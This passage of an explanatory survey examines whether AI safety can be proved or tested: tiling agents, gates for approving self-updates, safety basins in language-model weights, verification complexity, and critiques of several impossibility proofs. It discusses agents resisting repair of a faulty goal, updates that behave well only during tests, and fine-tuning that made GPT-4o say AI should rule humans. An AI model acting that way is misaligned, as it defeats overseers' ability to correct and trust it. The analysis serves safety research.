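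For this version, Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. One assumption rules out failures like the one with the buttons. Another allows each modification to change the agent's response to only one observation, which is much less than retraining changes. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. This is like a chess player knowing exactly how strong her next move will be before she has found it. Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

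*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes a weaker assumption. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, then a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The paper argues that for a suitable learning agent the average error tends to zero. But the average could still tend to zero if the agent made a large error in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unsafe rewrite may be enough to remove a safeguard.

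### Testing each successor

Developers usually approve updates by testing them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model the test as a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects an update. They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone can construct an update that runs the gate on its own code, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Randomising the gate doesn't help, because if a randomised gate had at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong on each update, a program could simulate all its possible coin tosses and always get the right answer, which the proof rules out.

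A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. An agent that requires proof before it accepts an update is cautious in the same way, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from approving even a copy of itself.

If the tests have a time limit and there are finitely many candidates, a gate can check them all and reliably find one that scores better on the tests. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while true performance falls. For example, tests of the pausing agent might last 1,000 steps. Each update could leave the criterion unchanged but make the agent slightly more reliable about asking for approval during those steps and less reliable afterwards.

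*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different risk, that a bad update passes by luck. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. If the limit is 5%, the first update might get an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the allowances never add up to more than 5%.

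Unlike the series of weaker theories, this budget never runs out, but later updates need more evidence. If an update qualifies only when testing shows that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, the first update needs about 3,700 consecutive failure-free runs and the tenth about 9,900. The guarantee holds only for the chosen evaluation, so it does not prevent the decline that Moser and colleagues describe. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise forgoes full certification because of the Löbian obstacle, and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

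### Keeping a mistaken criterion

None of these methods checks whether the original criterion was right. If T contains the false axiom that every file has a backup, the agent can approve a successor that shares the axiom, and both will delete files that nobody can recover. A realistic agent likewise protects whatever utility function it starts with, and Everitt and colleagues concede that this helps little if the function is bad.

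In Carey's machine with the sign error, the faulty formula scores the risky action 53 points above the safe one even when the risky action is disastrous. The repaired machine would take the safe action, so a realistic agent with the faulty formula would resist the repair, for the same reason that it refuses to make its utility permanently 1.

The problem also affects agents that are supposed to improve their goals. If an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, the agent evaluates those changes using its present function, so it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, and so lose the chance to discover that its model of the world is wrong.

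Demski and colleagues suggest applying the same notion of trust to people. An agent that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere when they try to modify it. The realistic agent trusts its own later versions but does not trust its designers in this way, unless its utility function gives it a reason to accept correction, as Hudson's transformed goals do.

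## How much can a safe model be altered before it becomes unsafe, and can this be proved?

Developers often alter a model after testing it, by retraining it, adapting it to a new task, or rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Here the state is the list of weights, and safe behaviour is stable if it survives every small enough change to that list. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims to prove that safe behaviour is never stable in this sense.

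### The measure-zero claim

Yao's theorem is that the "robustly ε-safe" settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero. A set has measure zero if boxes with an arbitrarily small total volume can cover it, as with a point on a line or a line in a plane. Weights picked at random from a continuous range have zero chance of landing in such a set. Yao presents the theorem as one of five proofs that alignment through machine learning is impossible.

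If the theorem were true, the set of safe models would have measure zero. Every ball around a model has positive volume, so this set could not contain one. An arbitrarily small change could therefore make any safe model unsafe, and a random change almost certainly would. With weights as states, "safe" would not even be topologically stable.

Whether the claim is plausible depends on what counts as safe. Suppose pausing agents differ only in their threshold, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If safety requires a threshold of exactly 0.6, the set of safe thresholds has length zero. If it requires only that the agent pause at every score above 0.6, all thresholds from 0 to 0.6 are safe, which is three fifths of the range.

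Yao calls a policy ε-robustly safe if, for every input x and every input x′ closer to x than ε, the output at x′ is not catastrophic. Since x already ranges over all inputs, ε makes no difference, and the definition only requires that no input lead to a catastrophic output. Yao also treats an output as harmful or harmless regardless of the input, so if pausing is harmless, an agent that always pauses is safe. A ReLU network with a limited range of inputs always pauses if its final constant is large enough to outweigh everything else, and it still does so after small changes to its weights. The safe set therefore has a positive volume, and the theorem is false under Yao's own definition.

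### Where does the proof go wrong?

The proof uses a different definition, in which a network with weights w is safe if M(w), the smallest distance from any input to the network's decision boundary, is at least ε. Points on the boundary are themselves inputs, at distance zero from it, so M(w) is zero for every network that has a boundary. Only networks without a boundary can therefore count as safe, as in Hornischer's Theorem 1.

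One could repair this by measuring the distance only from a finite list of test inputs. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the safe set has a positive volume. By a theorem of Lebesgue's, it contains a density point w₀, which means that the safe share of a ball around w₀ approaches 100% as the ball shrinks.
2. M varies continuously with the weights, and in general some direction lowers it.
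3. A small step in that direction takes M below ε, so there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to w₀.
4. This contradicts the assumption that w₀ is a density point.

Step 3 works only if M(w₀) is exactly ε. If the margin is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, continuity implies that a small enough step leaves the margin above 0.05. For test scores of 0.30 and 0.70, every threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 has a margin of at least 0.05.

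Step 4 would fail even if step 3 were correct. A density point of the safe set can have unsafe points arbitrarily close to it, as long as their share of the surrounding region shrinks to zero as the region shrinks around the point. For example, if the unsafe points between 0 and 1 are the fractions, every interval in that range contains unsafe points, but the safe points have a total length of 1.

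Yao also argues that training almost never reaches the safe set, because a generic path misses any set that is thin enough. This argument needs a stronger assumption than measure zero, because a line has measure zero in a plane and a path across the plane can easily cross it. Yao adopts the stronger assumption as an axiom. Training also doesn't follow a generic path. For example, a procedure that reduces the squared difference between the threshold and 0.6 moves toward 0.6 from any starting point, even though a single point has length zero.

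### What does a tolerance change?

Let h(w) be the expected harm from a model with weights w, and call the model acceptable if h(w) is below some limit δ. If h is continuous, every model close enough to an acceptable one is also acceptable. For example, if h(w) is 0.004 and δ is 0.01, then h changes by less than 0.006 within some distance of w, so every model within that distance is acceptable. The acceptable models therefore form an open set, and a non-empty open set has positive volume. So if even one acceptable model exists, the claim that acceptable models have measure zero is false for that δ.

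Continuity is a mild assumption for language models that choose their words at random. The probability of each answer varies continuously with the weights, so the average harm over a fixed list of prompts does too, provided that answers have a limited length. Such a model usually gives every answer some probability, including harmful ones, so its expected harm is not exactly zero. The set of perfectly safe models is then empty and so has measure zero, but a developer cannot learn from this how often the model does harm.

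Yao claims that the theorem also holds with a tolerance ε. To show this, Yao assumes a continuous measure of error, finds a tolerance δ smaller than ε for which the safe set has measure zero, and then states that the safe set for ε lies inside the one for δ. The inclusion runs the other way, because a looser tolerance admits more policies, so a proof checker would reject this step. In the paper, dated June 2025, Yao mentions an unfinished machine-checked version.

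Yao's simulation is also evidence against acceptable policies having measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01, whereas the expected number would be 0 if acceptable policies had measure zero. Acceptable policies were still rare, but their rarity under random sampling doesn't determine how stable each one is.

### The safety basin

Continuity guarantees that an acceptable model has some neighbourhood of acceptable models, but it doesn't determine how large that neighbourhood is. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured its size for four open language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random direction and scaled it so that, in each layer, it had the same length as the layer's weight vector. They added α times this direction to the model's weights, for α from −0.5 to 0.5. With α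 = 0.1, each layer's weights move by a tenth of their length. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse.

For small values of α, the altered models were about as safe as the original. Beyond some distance, safety collapsed almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. It appeared in all four models, and also when the researchers used another set of harmful requests or had a separate model judge the answers. LLaMA2 had a wider basin with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion.

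The VISAGE score summarises each landscape as the average percentage of harmful requests that the altered models refuse.

| Model | Failures to refuse before any change, out of 520 | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | 2 | 90.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 1 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 6 | 82.0 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 13 | 77.4 |

The unaltered models were all close to perfect, so an ordinary safety test would have shown little about how they respond to changes in their weights. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. When LLaMA2's prompt replaced their own, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score rose from 74 to 86, but version 0.2's fell from 82 to 74. The state should therefore include the system prompt as well as the weights.

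As written, the VISAGE formula leaves out altered models that fail on every request, so it can give the same score to safety basins of different widths. A model that refused everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, the same as one that refused everything up to α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave measures of width for later. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which averages over 100 random directions, instead describes it as a measure of the basin's volume. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare four ways of fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, and takes a higher score to mean safety over a wider range of changes. Neither reading is justified if the average leaves out complete failures.

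Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA2 wrote fluent text when α was between about −0.4 and 0.4, and gibberish outside that range. A test based on refusal phrases can count gibberish as a failure to refuse. But not all failures inside the range are gibberish, since at α = −0.25 the model fluently answered a harmful request that it refused at α = 0.25. The same example shows that changes in opposite directions along one line can have different effects.

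### How typical is the basin?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that at σ = 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged. Testing 44 random directions is enough to show this if none changes the score, because the chance of that result would be below 1% if at least 10% of all directions changed it.

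Chen and colleagues also found basins for mathematics and coding, whereas Peng and colleagues had found that ability declines gradually and only safety has a basin. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues saw basins mainly when they marked written answers right or wrong, and a smooth landscape when they scored the probabilities that the model assigned to answers. The pausing agent has a similar flat region, since its choice stays the same while its score falls from 0.80 towards 0.60. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring isn't the whole explanation, because a model inside the basin often words its answer differently but still gets it right.

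Fine-tuning doesn't move a model's weights at random, so they also examined directions produced by actual training. One direction led from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version. Safety behaved much as it did in random directions and was lost only outside the basin. Another direction came from one round of training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers that differs more from the original training data. In this direction, the basin was narrower and its edges were sharper. Training on a harmless dataset can therefore move the weights in a direction where safety is lost after a smaller change than in a random direction.

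### Why don't random directions bound the worst one?

Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction for each model, and found that every ability they measured had collapsed even at the smallest distance they tried. *AsFT* (2025) likewise found that the width of the safety basin varies greatly with direction. A model could move a long way along the line between its weights before and after safety training and stay safe, but in some other directions it soon became unsafe.

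This is compatible with the results for random directions because a model has so many weights. With 7 billion weights and σ = 0.01, the typical length of the noise is 0.01 times the square root of 7 billion, or about 837. But the noise is spread over 7 billion dimensions, so its component along any one fixed direction is typically about 0.01. Suppose a model fails as soon as it moves more than 0.1 in one particular direction. Random noise reveals the failure only if its component in that direction is more than ten standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 10²³ attempts. A tester would therefore see the altered models stay safe after moving about 837, although a move of slightly more than 0.1 could make the model unsafe. Random testing misses adversarial images for a similar reason.

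To bound the worst direction, Chen and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the weights instead of the input. If the model with noisy weights has an average safety score p, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance D, the earlier formula guarantees a score of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ) for the new model with the same noise. This holds for any fine-tuning, whatever the data. For Qwen2.5-7B, they establish a p of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003, which gives these guarantees:

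| Distance D moved by the weights | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The noise in this test has a typical length of about 250, but the guarantee is almost worthless at a distance of 0.01. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.01 is about 0.00006. Changing 27,000 of the 7 billion weights by one such step each would make D equal 0.01. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose. Training models to tolerate more noise could improve it, since the permitted distance grows in proportion to σ. Chen's team tried this with a small GPT-2 model of 127 million weights, adding noise to the weights throughout training. The model then lost less of its earlier ability when they fine-tuned it on new data, but they measured general language ability rather than safety.

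Stability under small changes to the weights also implies some stability under small changes to the input. A language model's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so changing that matrix can have the same effect as changing the input. If no small change to the first layer makes the model unsafe, then no sufficiently small change to the input does either. This covers few changes to real prompts, because replacing one word with another usually changes the input by a large amount. Chen and colleagues mention exceptions, such as "hi" with and without a space in front.

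### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

All these measurements assume that the distance between two lists of weights is a sensible measure of similarity. Suppose the pausing agent multiplies its score x by a weight a and pauses if the result exceeds b.

| a | b | Pauses when x is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1, so never |

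The first two agents behave identically even though they are more than 115 apart. The last two are only 0.004 apart, yet one of them never pauses. Large networks can also have different weights but the same behaviour. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network does, and neither does swapping two units together with their connections. Peng and colleagues scale their directions layer by layer, which removes some of this arbitrariness but not all of it, because two weights in the same layer may affect behaviour to very different degrees.

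Another option is to measure a change by the data that caused it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as that AI should rule over humans. The original model never gave such answers. An expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

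A control experiment used the same code, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. So the number of examples and the code in them didn't determine how far the model's behaviour changed. GPT-4o's weights aren't public, so outsiders cannot place the two versions in a safety basin. A developer who tested the misaligned model only on coding tasks would have missed most of the change.

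### Can a verifier prove that a network is safe?

Tests of random directions do not establish the worst case, and the smoothing bound is too weak to do so. The remaining option is to prove that a network never produces a forbidden output. If the weights of a ReLU network are fixed, and it is also fixed which units pass their input on and which output zero, the network is linear. Standard methods can then determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. A program can therefore always find the answer by trying every combination of units, but a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations.

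Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem of finding such an input is NP-complete. One can check a proposed input quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. To see why, take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and let the inputs range from 0 to 1. For each input, the network computes

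ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2xᵢ),

which equals 1 if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and is lower in between. For each clause, it computes a number such as

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is never above 1 and, when the inputs are 0 or 1, equals 1 exactly if the clause is true. The network then adds everything up. With 20 inputs and 50 clauses, the sum can reach 70 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Finding out whether it reaches 70 therefore settles whether the formula can be true, a standard NP-complete problem.

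Yao proves a version of this for safety, and this part of the paper holds up better than the measure-zero theorem. The policy evaluates a logical formula and behaves safely only when the formula is true, so it is always safe exactly when the formula is true for all inputs. The proof covers tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ for inputs of m bits, or about one in a million for 20 bits, so a single unsafe input exceeds the tolerance. Larger tolerances are easier to check if the inputs are random, because repeated tests can then bound the failure rate, as with the 3,000 shutdown runs.

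NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases in an infinite family of networks, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Suppose a network contains the unit ReLU(x − 0.6), where x is a score. If x is between 0.65 and 0.75, the unit always outputs x − 0.6, so a verifier has only one case to check. If x is between 0.55 and 0.65, the verifier has two cases to check, because the unit outputs zero for scores below 0.6. Practical verifiers first compute bounds on every unit, then split into cases only where the bounds allow both. They work best for small input ranges and for image classifiers and controllers far smaller than a leading language model.

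Proving that safety survives a change to the weights is harder. If the weights of two successive layers can both vary, their effects multiply, so the problem is not linear even when the set of active units is fixed. For a language model, someone must also define "harmful" as a precise condition on the output before verification can start.

### Undecidability and finite models

Nayebi proves a stronger limit for agents in general: no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility. The proof turns an arbitrary program P into an agent that runs P step by step, does nothing else while P runs, and breaks a rule if P stops. A program that could decide this for every agent could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

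This limit doesn't apply to a fixed model with a fixed amount of memory in a finite environment. Such a system has finitely many configurations, so in principle one can work out every configuration it could reach. The number can be very large. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. The limit applies again if the model can write to unlimited external memory, because it can then carry out any computation. Even then, the limit rules out only a method that works for every agent. It is still easy to prove, for example, that an agent whose only action is to wait will never delete a file.

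Nayebi suggests checking agents only for a limited number of steps, and states that this makes it possible to decide efficiently whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This seems too strong. Suppose the agent receives 100 random bits from its environment and breaks a rule in its first step if some formula is false for those bits. The probability of a violation is zero exactly if the formula is always true, and deciding whether it is always true is the problem in Yao's proof. If Nayebi's claim were true, there would be a fast randomised method for a whole class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. If the formula is false for only one combination of bits, a tester would see a violation about once in 10³⁰ runs. Repeated runs can efficiently show that a violation is unlikely, which is a weaker guarantee.

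### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any reliable filter against harmful prompts. Vassilev considers a checker that accepts a statement only if it has a valid proof. For any such checker, the theorem implies that some true statement about the forbidden prompts has no proof the checker would accept.

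The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n" is true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of length n or less. A program can search through all prompts and proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then output that x. The number n takes up only about log₂ n bits of the program, so for large n the program is shorter than n. If it found a proof, it would output x despite being shorter than n, and the statement would be false. So the checker can't accept a proof of the statement for any prompt.

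The unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, and so is one that admits only prompts from a short list that someone has checked. Neither would be much use in a general assistant, where the practical difficulty is blocking harmful requests while letting useful ones through. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous wording illustrate that difficulty, but the theorem doesn't address it.

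Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one case of that proof, the statement about x is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker rejects a false statement, but the theorem is that there is a true statement the checker cannot verify. This case always arises when n is large enough, since a program can contain the prompt that it outputs. A maximum length also makes the number of prompts finite, so if "harmful" has a definite meaning, a table could list the right decision for each prompt. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, although no computer could store it for a realistic maximum length.
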